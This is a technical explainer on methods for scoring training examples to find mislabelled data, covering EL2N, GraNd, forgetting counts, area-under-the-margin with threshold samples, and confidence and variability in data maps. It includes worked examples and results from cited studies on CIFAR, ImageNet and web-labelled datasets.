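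GraNd is costly to compute because it needs a full gradient for every example. EL2N is a cheaper approximation. By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over the classes, $g = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\psi_k$. Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $y_k$ is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others, and $\psi_k$ is the gradient of the logit of class $k$. If the vectors $\psi_k$ are roughly perpendicular and similar in length, both across classes and across examples, the length of $g$ is roughly proportional to the length of the error vector $p - y$. EL2N is the latter, again averaged over runs:

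$$\text{EL2N}_t = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t - y \rVert_2$$

The network gave the photograph from the first section probabilities of about 0.87 for "bird", 0.12 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". If its label is "bird", the error vector is about (−0.13, 0.12, 0.02), with a length of 0.18. If its label is "dog", the vector is about (0.87, −0.88, 0.02), with a length of 1.24. The score reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, when the network is certain of a single wrong class. If the network is evenly split between the assigned class and one other, the score is only 0.71.

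The highest EL2N scores therefore go to examples where the network confidently predicts a class other than the label, such as an ordinary bird labelled "dog". A correctly labelled rare dog may only leave the network uncertain, which gives a lower score, but if it looks enough like a cat, it can score as high as the bird.

EL2N is close to a rescaled loss. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) point out in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* that, with two classes, EL2N from a single run equals $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - e^{-\text{loss}})$ and so ranks examples exactly as the loss does. With ten classes, it always lies between 1.05 and 1.41 times $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the assigned label. EL2N therefore has the same difficulty with rare examples as the loss. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) notes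 that EL2N also has this difficulty with ambiguous examples, and that it was never meant to detect wrong labels.

### Pruning half of CIFAR-10

Paul and colleagues computed EL2N after 20 epochs and averaged it over ten runs. They then removed the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 and trained new networks on the rest, with the same number of updates as for the full training set. Test accuracy was slightly higher than with the full set. On CIFAR-100, they could remove a quarter of the images and lose about 1% accuracy at most. Scores from one type of network also worked for pruning the training data of another.

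Averaging the scores over runs was essential, since scores from a single run gave noticeably worse subsets. The label was also essential. The researchers tried three variants of the scores that ignore it, and none chose subsets much better than random ones. EL2N is useful on clean data because it compares the network's output with the assigned label, but this comparison also means that a wrong label raises the score.

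The paper originally also reported that GraNd could select good subsets before any training, but Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this. GraNd scores from untrained networks did no better than random pruning, and they closely followed the length of the input as a vector of pixel values. A linear classifier shows why. Its gradient has length $\lVert p - y \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert$, where $x$ is the input. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so $\lVert p - y \rVert$ is about 0.95 for every image, whatever its label, leaving only $\lVert x \rVert$ to distinguish images.

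Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in a software library. When loading the network saved at step 0, the library treated the zero as a missing step number and loaded the most recent network instead, so the scores "at initialisation" had come from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper. The results for EL2N at epoch 20 and for GraNd later in training did reproduce.

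### How far the rankings can be trusted

Even when two rankings are highly correlated, the ranks of individual examples can be very uncertain. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 40 times and compared forgetting counts, EL2N, GraNd and several other scores. They averaged each score over five runs, then over five different runs. Between the two averages, the median change in an example's rank was 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places, depending on the score. Splitting the data in half by one average instead of the other would move between 5% and 20% of the examples to the other half.

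Hard examples generally had the most variable scores. Easy examples varied less, but their scores were so close together that small differences could reorder them. Someone who uses a ranking to choose particular images for deletion can therefore expect a different list from a new set of runs.

Kwok and colleagues also found that a single component accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores, and that all the scores reflected it about equally. They interpret this component as a shared notion of difficulty. If they are right, a high forgetting count and a high EL2N score provide mostly the same evidence, so combining them will do little to separate wrong labels from hard examples.

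Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, which compares networks trained with and without an example, may measure something different from EL2N. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores on 1,015 CIFAR-100 images. But Feldman and Zhang had selected these images as both memorised and useful, and a correlation across the whole dataset might not show up in such a narrow selection.

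### The best subset leaves out the highest scores

If the value of an example rose steadily with its EL2N score, the best subset of any size would be the highest-scoring examples. Paul and colleagues tested this by sorting the CIFAR-10 images by their EL2N scores after ten epochs and training a network on a sliding window containing 40% of them. They repeated the training with the window moved towards higher scores.

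Accuracy rose as the window moved up, until the window began to include the very highest scores. The best window left out the 500 or so highest-scoring images, or 1% of the dataset. When the researchers shuffled the labels of 10% of the images, the best window left out more of the top scorers.

The 500 images may not all be mislabelled, although their number is close to the 400 wrong labels the training set would contain if it had the 0.8% error rate that Guo estimates for CIFAR-10's test set. The top-scoring images that Paul and colleagues show are blurry, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds, and many of them are probably hard examples with correct labels.

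Whether leaving out the highest-scoring images helps also depends on how much data one keeps. With the original labels, it helped with a window of 40% but not with one of 50%, where including those images still raised accuracy, though by less and less. Paul and colleagues suggest that a few very difficult or mislabelled images do no damage when there is enough other data.

They found one hint that the highest-scoring examples behave differently from the merely difficult ones. For groups of 100 images with similar scores, they measured how quickly the network's internal response to the images changed from one epoch to the next. The response changed faster for groups with higher scores. But with 10% of the labels randomised, it changed much more slowly for the groups with the very highest scores. They hypothesise that the network is actively learning from hard examples but can make little progress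 on unrepresentative or mislabelled ones.

The sliding window suggests that a simple way to prune is to try several lower and upper cut-offs and keep the pair that gives the best accuracy on a validation set. Without a validation set, Paul and colleagues advise caution about excluding high-scoring examples, and cite Feldman's argument for memorising rare ones. The upper cut-off removes every example above it, so it limits the harm from wrong labels but doesn't distinguish them from rare examples.

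### What happens when many labels are wrong

Most studies that proposed these scores mentioned that wrong labels raise them, but did not test pruning a noisy dataset by removing the lowest-scoring examples first. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, did this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset with ten classes, and continued until almost no data remained. They averaged the scores over ten networks, counting forgetting events over 200 epochs and computing EL2N after 20 epochs.

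With 30% of the labels replaced at random, the usual practice of pruning the lowest-scoring examples first failed badly for both scores, because it raised the share of wrong labels in the remaining data. If a ranking put every wrong label at the top, removing the lowest-scoring 40% of the data would raise that share from 30% to half, and removing 70% would leave only wrong labels. The real rankings were less extreme, but mislabelled examples still tended strongly to be among the last removed.

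Horváth and colleagues ran a harsher version of the test, keeping only the quarter of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores. They used the original labels, labels with uniform noise, and two sets of labels from human annotators. One human set uses the majority vote of each image's three annotations, and the other uses a wrong annotation wherever there is one. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

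| Training labels | Share wrong | Highest-EL2N quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | close to 0% | 83.6 | 87.8 |
| Uniform noise | 10% | 27.5 | 81.8 |
| Human, majority vote | 9% | 48.0 | 83.4 |
| Human, worst annotation | 40% | 5.4 | 62.3 |

Even with the original labels, training on the highest-scoring quarter gave lower accuracy than training on a random quarter. This agrees with Paul and colleagues, who saw accuracy drop sharply when they pruned very heavily and suspected that they had removed whole groups of easier images. Most of the damage in the other rows comes from wrong labels, which made up 31% of the selected quarter with the majority vote and 92% with the worst annotations. With the worst annotations, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, because people tend to confuse the same classes and the network learned their confusions.

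The paper also proves that this failure follows from how well EL2N detects wrong labels. It measures detection by the AUROC, the probability that a random mislabelled example scores higher than a random correctly labelled one. Suppose the selected quarter is exactly as clean as the whole dataset. It then contains a quarter of the correctly labelled examples and leaves out three quarters of the mislabelled ones. Every selected example scores higher than every example left out. So among all pairs of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled example, the correctly labelled one scores higher in at least $0.25 \times 0.75$, or 18.75%.

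A cleaner quarter would need even more such pairs. If a score has fewer of them, meaning that its AUROC is above 0.8125, the selected quarter must contain a larger share of wrong labels than the dataset. When one keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the threshold is

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

and it doesn't depend on how many labels are wrong. On both sets of human labels, EL2N had an AUROC of 0.92. A perfect detector would be worse still, since with 10% wrong labels it would put all of them into the selected quarter and make up 40% of it. For anyone who keeps the highest scores, then, a difficulty score gets more dangerous as it gets better at finding wrong labels.

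Forgetting counts did much better than EL2N in these tests. With 10% uniform noise, the most forgotten quarter of CIFAR-10 gave 82.2%, about the same as a random quarter. When Horváth and colleagues changed the labels of the 25% of CIFAR-100 images with the longest gradients, only 3.7% of the most forgotten quarter was mislabelled. This seems to contradict Freese and Theunissen, whose networks failed with both scores.

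The difference may come from how the studies scored examples that the network never learned. Horváth and colleagues counted forgetting events in small networks over only 40 epochs, which is often too short for a network to fit a wrong label. Many mislabelled images would then have a record like 00000000 and a plain count of zero, so the method would discard them along with the easy images. Freese and Theunissen trained for 200 epochs and, like Toneva and colleagues, treated never-learned examples as forgotten infinitely often. If this explanation is right, Horváth and colleagues' good results came from a flaw in the plain count that happens to help when labels are noisy, and they would probably disappear with longer training.

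### Why reversing the order is no general cure

If difficulty scores rank wrong labels highest, an obvious remedy is to remove the highest-scoring examples first. Freese and Theunissen tried this on their noisy datasets, and accuracy rose at first. They compared the results with those of an ideal order, which removes all the mislabelled examples first and then the rest at random. Reversed EL2N came close to this ideal on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

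These conditions were favourable because the wrong labels were numerous and random, so the first 30% or so of the images removed could be largely mislabelled ones. Freese and Theunissen warn that artificial noise may make the results look too good, and say they don't know whether the results extend to larger datasets such as ImageNet. Networks more readily learn wrong labels that resemble correct ones, as a later section explains.

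A more basic problem with reversing the ranking is that it also discards hard examples. In a dataset with 700 easy, 200 hard and 100 mislabelled examples, suppose the hard and mislabelled ones have the 300 highest scores. Ideally, a subset of 500 would contain all 200 hard examples and 300 easy ones. Keeping the 500 highest-scoring examples includes all the mislabelled ones, which make up 20% of the subset. If the 500 lowest-scoring examples are kept instead, the subset has no wrong labels but contains only easy examples.

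If we knew that 100 labels were wrong, we could remove only the 100 highest-scoring examples. But if mislabelled and hard examples were thoroughly mixed within the top 300, this would remove only about 33 mislabelled examples, along with 67 hard ones. Real rankings are usually better than this, since wrong labels tend to score higher than hard examples, but some hard examples would still be lost. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that scores from training dynamics tend to rank examples from minority groups as difficult, so the lost examples would often come from those groups.

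Horváth and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by training on a clean but easy subset. They changed the labels of the 25% of CIFAR-10 images with the longest gradients, then kept the quarter of the data that a small-loss rule judged most likely to be correctly labelled. Only 0.05% of that quarter was mislabelled, but training on it gave 77.4% accuracy, not much more than the 74.7% from a random quarter. A rule that favours examples of middling difficulty, discussed in a later section on pruning noisy data, reached 85.9% even though 3.6% of its quarter was mislabelled.

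Results on the human labels show that the best way to rank images depends on how many labels are wrong. Horváth and colleagues kept the quarter of the images with the highest AUM (the average margin, explained in the next section), which were again mostly easy ones. When 40% of the labels were wrong, training on this quarter gave 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for a random quarter. When 9% were wrong, it gave 78.2%, compared with 83.4% for a random quarter, even though almost none of the selected images were mislabelled.

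The best examples to keep also depend on the amount of data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) develops a mathematical theory of pruning that favours keeping hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce. Freese and Theunissen's results on clean data partly agree. Moderate pruning worked about equally well whether they removed the easiest or the hardest examples first. When they removed nearly everything, the easiest examples made a better training set than the hardest, but a random selection was better than both, probably because it contained both easy and hard examples.

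## How does averaging the margin over training expose wrong labels?

Forgetting counts and EL2N came out of research on which examples to keep. Pleiss and colleagues wanted to know which ones to remove, so they looked for a score that would be low for wrong labels and higher for examples that are correct but difficult. They took the margin (the logit of the assigned label minus the largest other logit) and averaged it over the epochs of training:

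$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x) \Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of epochs and $z_i^{(t)}(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ for input $x$ at epoch $t$. AUM stands for area under the margin. On a plot of the logits over time, AUM is proportional to the area between the assigned label's curve and the highest other curve, counted as negative where the assigned label's curve is lower.

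The table shows invented margins for three examples over five epochs.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard dog, correctly labelled | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Rare dog, correctly labelled | −1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Bird labelled "dog" | −2 | −3 | −2.5 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 |

By epoch 5 the network predicts the assigned label for all three examples, and the rare dog and the mislabelled bird have the same margin. The bird still has a lower AUM than the rare dog because its margin was lower in every earlier epoch. The hard dog, which the network gets right from epoch 3 on, has a much higher AUM than either.

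A cut-off of −0.8 would remove the bird but also the rare dog. A cut-off of −1.2 would separate them, but someone cleaning a real dataset doesn't know where such a value lies, or whether there is one. If the rare dog looked a little more like a cat, its margins could be as low as the bird's. AUM reflects how strongly, and for how long, training on the other examples pushes the model away from a label, which can happen because the label is wrong or because the input resembles another class.

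### Why average, and why stop early

An example's margin fluctuates between epochs because updates on other examples also change its logits. Pleiss and colleagues plot the margins of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled image from CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. The curves cross several times, so which image looks more likely to be mislabelled depends on the epoch. The running averages of the margins separate after the first few epochs and stay apart.

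Averaging the margin over epochs can make mislabelled images much easier to tell from correctly labelled ones. Suppose the margin of a correctly labelled image is 1 higher on average than that of a mislabelled one, and each fluctuates around its own average with a standard deviation of 2. At a single epoch, the mislabelled image has the lower margin only 64% of the time. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging over 100 epochs cuts the standard deviation to 0.2, and the mislabelled image then almost always has the lower margin. In practice, fluctuations in neighbouring epochs are not independent, so the gain is smaller. Averaging also doesn't remove lasting differences, such as the low margin of a rare dog.

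Averaging also makes the ranking much more reproducible. Pleiss and colleagues compared six networks of different depths and designs on the noisy CIFAR-10 data. The rank correlation between any two networks was 0.97 or 0.98 for AUM, the averaged margin, but only 0.74 to 0.82 for the margin without averaging. This agreement doesn't mean the ranking is correct, since all six networks may give a low score to the same correctly labelled image of a rare dog.

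Averaging over all of training would include the epochs after the network has memorised the wrong labels. In the table above, the gap between the mislabelled bird and the rare dog shrinks from 0.75 after four epochs to 0.6 after five. Pleiss and colleagues therefore stop measuring when the learning rate first drops. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and a common schedule starts with a high rate and cuts it to a tenth at fixed epochs. While the updates are large, those from other images keep disturbing what the network has memorised about any one image. After the cut, the network settles and fits the labels it had not yet fitted.

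*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) supports this choice. It concludes that a high initial rate keeps networks from memorising noisy data, and that lowering the rate helps them learn complex patterns. But if some correctly labelled examples depend on complex patterns, the network may not have learned those examples by the time the measurement stops, and they would then have low AUMs too.

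Pleiss and colleagues measured AUM over the first 150 of 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and over the first 30 of 90 on ImageNet. For the two CIFAR datasets, they also cut the batch size from 256 to 64 while measuring. Smaller batches make the updates more erratic, which they found reduces memorisation.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, show how many wrong labels a margin measured late in training can miss. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. After two epochs, the network's prediction differed from the label for 39.5% of the examples, so their margin was negative. After 40 epochs, this was true of only 0.6%. Margins measured early can also mislead. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which the researchers treat as correct, the prediction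 differed from the label for 8.8% of examples after two epochs, probably in many cases because the network had not yet learned a hard example.

AUM needs a record of training, so it can't be computed from the finished model alone. For that situation, Li and colleagues compare the direction of an example's gradient with the typical direction for each class. On the same human labels, this method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, even after the network had fitted nearly all the wrong ones. The loss and two other gradient-based scores reached only 0.73 to 0.76.

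### Setting the cut-off with a class that does not exist

A cut-off of zero does not reliably separate mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones, even though a negative AUM means that the network on average scored another class higher than the given label. Pleiss and colleagues found that this cut-off would work fairly well on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, where most images with a negative AUM were mislabelled. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, however, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. The AUMs on real datasets also don't split into two groups with a gap between them, because their distribution has a single peak.

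They decided to create some wrong labels on purpose and see what AUMs these get. For $N$ training examples in $c$ classes, the procedure is:

1. Choose $N/(c+1)$ examples at random as threshold samples, and assign them to a new class, number $c+1$, which stands for nothing real. Add an output for this class to the network.
2. Train the network until the first drop in learning rate, and compute the AUM of every example.
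3. Find the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs, the value that only 1% of them exceed.
4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Repeat all this with different threshold samples, to judge the examples that had the fake label in the first run.

The CIFAR-100 experiments used a training set of 45,000 images, which gives 446 threshold samples. Only four or five of these have an AUM above the cut-off. Each of the two runs stops about halfway through a normal training schedule, so together they take about as much computation as training one network.

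Choosing $N/(c+1)$ samples makes the fake class as large as the average real one. Its images share nothing that distinguishes them from the rest, so the network can learn the fake label only by memorising it, as with a wrong label. Pleiss and colleagues could have used random real labels instead, but some of those would have happened to correct existing mistakes, and the real classes would have become noisier. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* also uses the fake class to set the cut-off for its entropy score.

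The 99th percentile cut-off limits how many wrong labels the procedure misses, but not how many correctly labelled examples it discards. If ordinary wrong labels get the same AUMs as threshold samples, about 99% of them fall below the cut-off. Threshold samples provide no information about the AUMs of correctly labelled examples, so any number of those may fall below the cut-off too. In the example with the dogs and the bird, a cut-off of −0.8 would discard the rare dog.

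A lower percentile removes fewer correctly labelled examples but misses more wrong labels. Pleiss and colleagues found that the choice made little difference in their tests. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, the final test error was 39% with the 99th percentile and 41% with the 90th. With the original labels, the error hardly changed.

### How many wrong labels it finds

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and recall is the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags. Pleiss and colleagues measured both under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of reduced ImageNet pictures. When many labels were wrong, precision and recall were consistently 90% or higher. AUM and the other methods they tested had the most difficulty on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet when few labels were wrong.

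Precision tends to fall when wrong labels are scarce, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 98% of the mislabelled examples and 5% of the correctly labelled ones. In 1,000 examples with 400 wrong labels, it flags 392 mislabelled examples and 30 correctly labelled ones, for a precision of 93%. With 100 wrong labels, it flags 98 mislabelled examples and 45 correctly labelled ones, and precision drops to 69%.

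Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment and reported the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. It rose from 0.745 with 10% wrong labels to 0.864 with 20%, 0.902 with 30% and 0.920 with 40%. Most curated datasets have noise levels closer to 10% than to 40%, so the high-noise results overstate how well the method would work on them.

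### What removal does to test error

Pleiss and colleagues then removed the flagged examples and trained a new network on the rest. The table gives its percentage test error on CIFAR-100 for each share of labels replaced under uniform noise.

| Training data | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50.4 | 62.5 | 76.2 | 91.8 |
| After removing flagged images | 34.5 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 68.3 |
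| Only images whose labels were not replaced | 35.5 | 39.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 |

AUM had the lowest error of all the methods compared, including Han and colleagues' method, whose error was 35.9% at 20% noise and 89.1% at 80%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, removing the examples AUM flagged lowered the error from 43.3% to 12.5%, against 9.7% for a network trained only on the images with unchanged labels.

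They also cleaned datasets to which they had added no noise. WebVision50 has about 100,000 pictures from web searches, labelled with the search terms. Clothing1M has a million clothing pictures with labels from the same kind of source, and Clothing100K is a subset of it.

| Dataset | Share removed | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| Clothing100K | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
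| Clothing1M | 10.7% | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

The largest gains came on the web data, where one would expect the most wrong labels. Removal didn't help on ImageNet, where the 0.2-point difference comes from one training run per condition and may well be chance. Pleiss and colleagues weren't surprised that the method found little there, because people had annotated ImageNet carefully. That explanation is less convincing now that Volkov and colleagues have found that about 12% of the validation labels are wrong. If the training set has a similar error rate, removing 2.7% of its images left most of the wrong labels in place.

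The share of examples that AUM removes is also a poor estimate of the share that are mislabelled. AUM flagged 16.7% of Clothing100K but only 10.7% of the full dataset it was drawn from. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may be harder to identify in larger datasets, because a network needs more training to memorise them.

### Why a lower error does not prove that the labels were wrong

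On CIFAR-100 with 20% and 40% noise, a network trained on data cleaned with AUM had a lower error than one trained only on the images that kept their original labels. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that AUM also found mislabelled and ambiguous images in the original dataset. This is plausible because Northcutt and colleagues found that at least 5.85% of the labels in CIFAR-100's test set are wrong, and the training set probably has similar problems.

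But on the original CIFAR-100, AUM removed 13% of the images, more than twice that figure. Most of the removed images were not mislabelled, unless the training labels are much worse than the test labels or Northcutt and colleagues missed more than half of the errors. Some were probably ambiguous, like the pictures Toneva and colleagues found twice in the dataset under different labels, such as "girl" and "baby". Removing one copy may help the network. Other removed images may have been hard examples that this fairly small network could not use well.

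The training procedure may also have contributed. After removing images, Pleiss and colleagues reduced the batch size to keep the number of updates the same. If a quarter of the images were removed, the batch size would fall from 256 to 192. Each remaining image is used as often as before, but smaller batches make the updates noisier, which can change the test error. The comparison with the network trained on only the correctly labelled images is fair only if its batch size was reduced in the same way.

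In another test, Pleiss and colleagues removed different amounts of CIFAR-100, either at random or in order of AUM, lowest first. Random removal always raised the error. Removal by AUM lowered it at first, and the error was lowest at about the cut-off set by the threshold samples. Images with low AUMs therefore help this network less than random ones do, and the cut-off is a sensible place to stop if the aim is average accuracy. Finding out how many of them are mislabelled would require looking at the images. Average error could also fall while accuracy on rare subpopulations gets worse, as Feldman's argument would predict if the removed images include the only examples of their kind.

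### When one wrong label is common

Threshold samples fail when wrong labels are systematic. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, and 40% of its birds carry the label "dog" while the rest are correctly labelled. Suppose also that the network's probabilities for a picture of a bird match the frequencies of the labels that birds have. Under the softmax function, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a bird labelled "dog" has a margin of

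$$\ln \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.4$$

The procedure moves one in eleven images to the fake class. For a bird, the network therefore gives the fake class a probability of 1/11 and "bird" a probability of 0.6 × 10/11, or 6/11. A threshold sample that shows a bird has a margin of

$$\ln \frac{1/11}{6/11} = \ln \frac{1}{6} \approx -1.8$$

With a cut-off near −1.8, the method does not flag the bird labelled "dog". Under uniform noise at the same rate, each of the nine wrong labels would appear on only 4.4% of the birds. The margin of a mislabelled bird would then be $\ln(0.044/0.6)$, or about −2.6, and the method would flag it.

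In general, a wrong label goes undetected if it is more common among birds than the fake label, which means more than $1/c$ of birds carry it when there are $c$ classes. With ten classes the limit is 10%, so the method should already fail at 20% asymmetric noise. Yet Pleiss and colleagues found high precision and recall at 20%, and recall dropped only at 30% and 40%. This is probably because the cut-off is the 99th percentile of the threshold samples, which is higher than their typical value. To catch the mislabelled birds, the cut-off has to exceed that typical value by about 0.7 at 20% noise and 1.4 at 40%.

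The table gives the measured test errors in per cent. In these experiments, labels moved to the next class in a fixed order.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 23.7 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 61.8 |
| After removing flagged images | 10.3 | 41.3 | 40.3 | 59.8 |
| Only correctly labelled images | 9.2 | 10.8 | 35.3 | 38.8 |

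At 40% noise, AUM cleaning achieved almost nothing, whereas a noise-resistant loss function reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 16.0%. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that such extreme noise is uncommon in practice, since AUM worked on real datasets. They are probably right about the dataset as a whole, but the calculation applies to each pair of classes separately. A dataset with few wrong labels overall can still contain two classes that people often confuse, such as two similar species of snake.

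The error here comes more from the cut-off than from the score. In the same calculation, a correctly labelled bird has a margin of about +0.4, so AUM still ranks it above the mislabelled one, and a cut-off of zero would separate them. On CIFAR-100, though, a cut-off of zero could discard up to 40% of the correctly labelled images.

### Changes to the cut-off and the average

Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) use zero as the cutoff in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for data in tables, are built by adding small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They average the margin over the last five rounds and use no threshold samples. They report that their detection methods correctly classified more than 99% of the labels in Adult, a two-class set of census records,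 as right or wrong. This measure is lenient when few labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, a detector that flags nothing still classifies 90% correctly.

Another option is to drop a fixed share of the examples. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2022), in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin*, adapt AUM to images that several people have labelled. They compute it for each person's label, using probabilities instead of logits, and give more weight to people who seem reliable on that kind of image. They then drop the 1% to 10% of images with the lowest scores, which they regard as too ambiguous to learn from. On LabelMe, a set of 1,000 training images with up to three labels each, this filtering raised the accuracy of a method that models the annotators' confusions from 88.1% to 89.2%. On CIFAR-10 images with about 50 labels each, accuracy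 was 72.7% with filtering and 72.5% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Pellegrino and colleagues changed the training that produces the margins. After one epoch of ordinary training, they switched to a loss function that ignores any example whose assigned label has a probability of 2.5% or less, which gives the network less opportunity to memorise wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, this raised the F1 score of AUM from 0.745 to 0.882 with 10% wrong labels, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.886 with 40%. A second loss function, which only reduces the weight of such examples, gave small gains throughout. Ignoring improbable labels could prevent the network from learning rare examples, because it never trains on them. Xia and colleagues described the same risk for the small-loss rule.

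*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) addresses this confusion of rare examples with mislabelled ones more directly. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be underconfident about small classes, which lowers the margins of their examples. In a set of text messages in which 10% were spam, the five messages with the lowest AUMs were all labelled "spam", three of them correctly. The researchers therefore calibrate the classifier first, adjusting its probabilities until they match how often each class is correct in a separate set of examples. A few dozen examples are enough to help. After calibration, three of the five most suspicious messages were mislabelled, two of them spam labelled as legitimate.

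Filtering with calibrated AUM gave a lower test loss than filtering with ordinary AUM on 15 of 19 text and tabular datasets, and a higher loss on one. The classifiers were linear, so the gain may differ for deep networks. Calibration corrects for class size, so it probably helps less with an unusual example in a large class, such as a hairless dog among ordinary dogs.

*MarginMatch* (Sosea and Caragea, 2023) gives recent margins more weight in the average. It trains a network on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which the network labels with its own predictions. The network learns from a predicted label only if the image's average margin for that class exceeds a cut-off, which is set using a fake class containing 5% of the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100 with four labelled images per class, the weighted average gave a test error of 36.97%, or 37.91% in another of the paper's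 experiments. A plain average gave 39.72%, hardly better than the 39.99% of an earlier method that doesn't use margins.

The advice to rely on early epochs suits datasets with fixed labels, where the network trains on the wrong labels too and its later margins reflect memorisation. In MarginMatch, the network doesn't train on labels below the cut-off, so it is less likely to memorise them, and its later predictions are usually better than its early ones.

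Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, replaced the average with a second neural network. It takes the probability of an example's assigned label at every epoch as input and estimates whether the label is wrong. They trained it on CIFAR-100 after deliberately changing some labels, then applied it to other datasets without further training. Removing the examples it flagged gave 81.4% accuracy on WebVision50 and 68.2% on Clothing100K, compared with 80.2% and 66.5% for AUM. It also detected asymmetric noise better than AUM did, but AUM cleaning gave slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% or 80% uniform noise.

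Jia and colleagues examined which epochs influenced this detector for three mislabelled images. The epochs before the first drop in learning rate had the most influence, which is consistent with Pleiss and colleagues' choice to use only those epochs. But the detector also used later epochs, in which the probability the model assigns to a wrong label varies more than the probability it assigns to a correct one. AUM leaves out those later epochs, and an average would not capture the variation anyway.

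## What do the spread and shape of an example's training record add to its average?

AUM reduces a training record to one average, so examples with very different records can get the same score. For example, a network may learn one image late but steadily, and keep changing its prediction for another. Some methods therefore also measure how much the predictions vary, and others use the whole record.

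### Confidence and variability

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability that a network gives to an example's assigned label at the end of each epoch. If $p_e$ is this probability at epoch $e$ and there are $E$ epochs, the example's confidence and variability are its mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \mu)^2}$$

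A data map plots every training example with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy-to-learn", and those with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn". Examples with high variability are "ambiguous", meaning only that the network's output for the assigned label changes a lot during training. Such an example may still have just one defensible label, so "high-variability" is a less misleading name.

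The table gives invented probabilities for four images over five epochs.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Rare dog, learned late | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Blurred dog, learned and forgotten | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Bird labelled "dog" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

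Here the mislabelled bird is in the hard-to-learn region and the rare dog is in the high-variability region. But a rare dog that the network didn't learn until after the fifth epoch would be next to the bird.

An example's confidence limits its variability. A probability with mean $\mu$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 0.5 when confidence is 0.5 but only 0.3 when confidence is 0.1. Very high variability is possible only at moderate confidence, so data maps bulge to the right in the middle.

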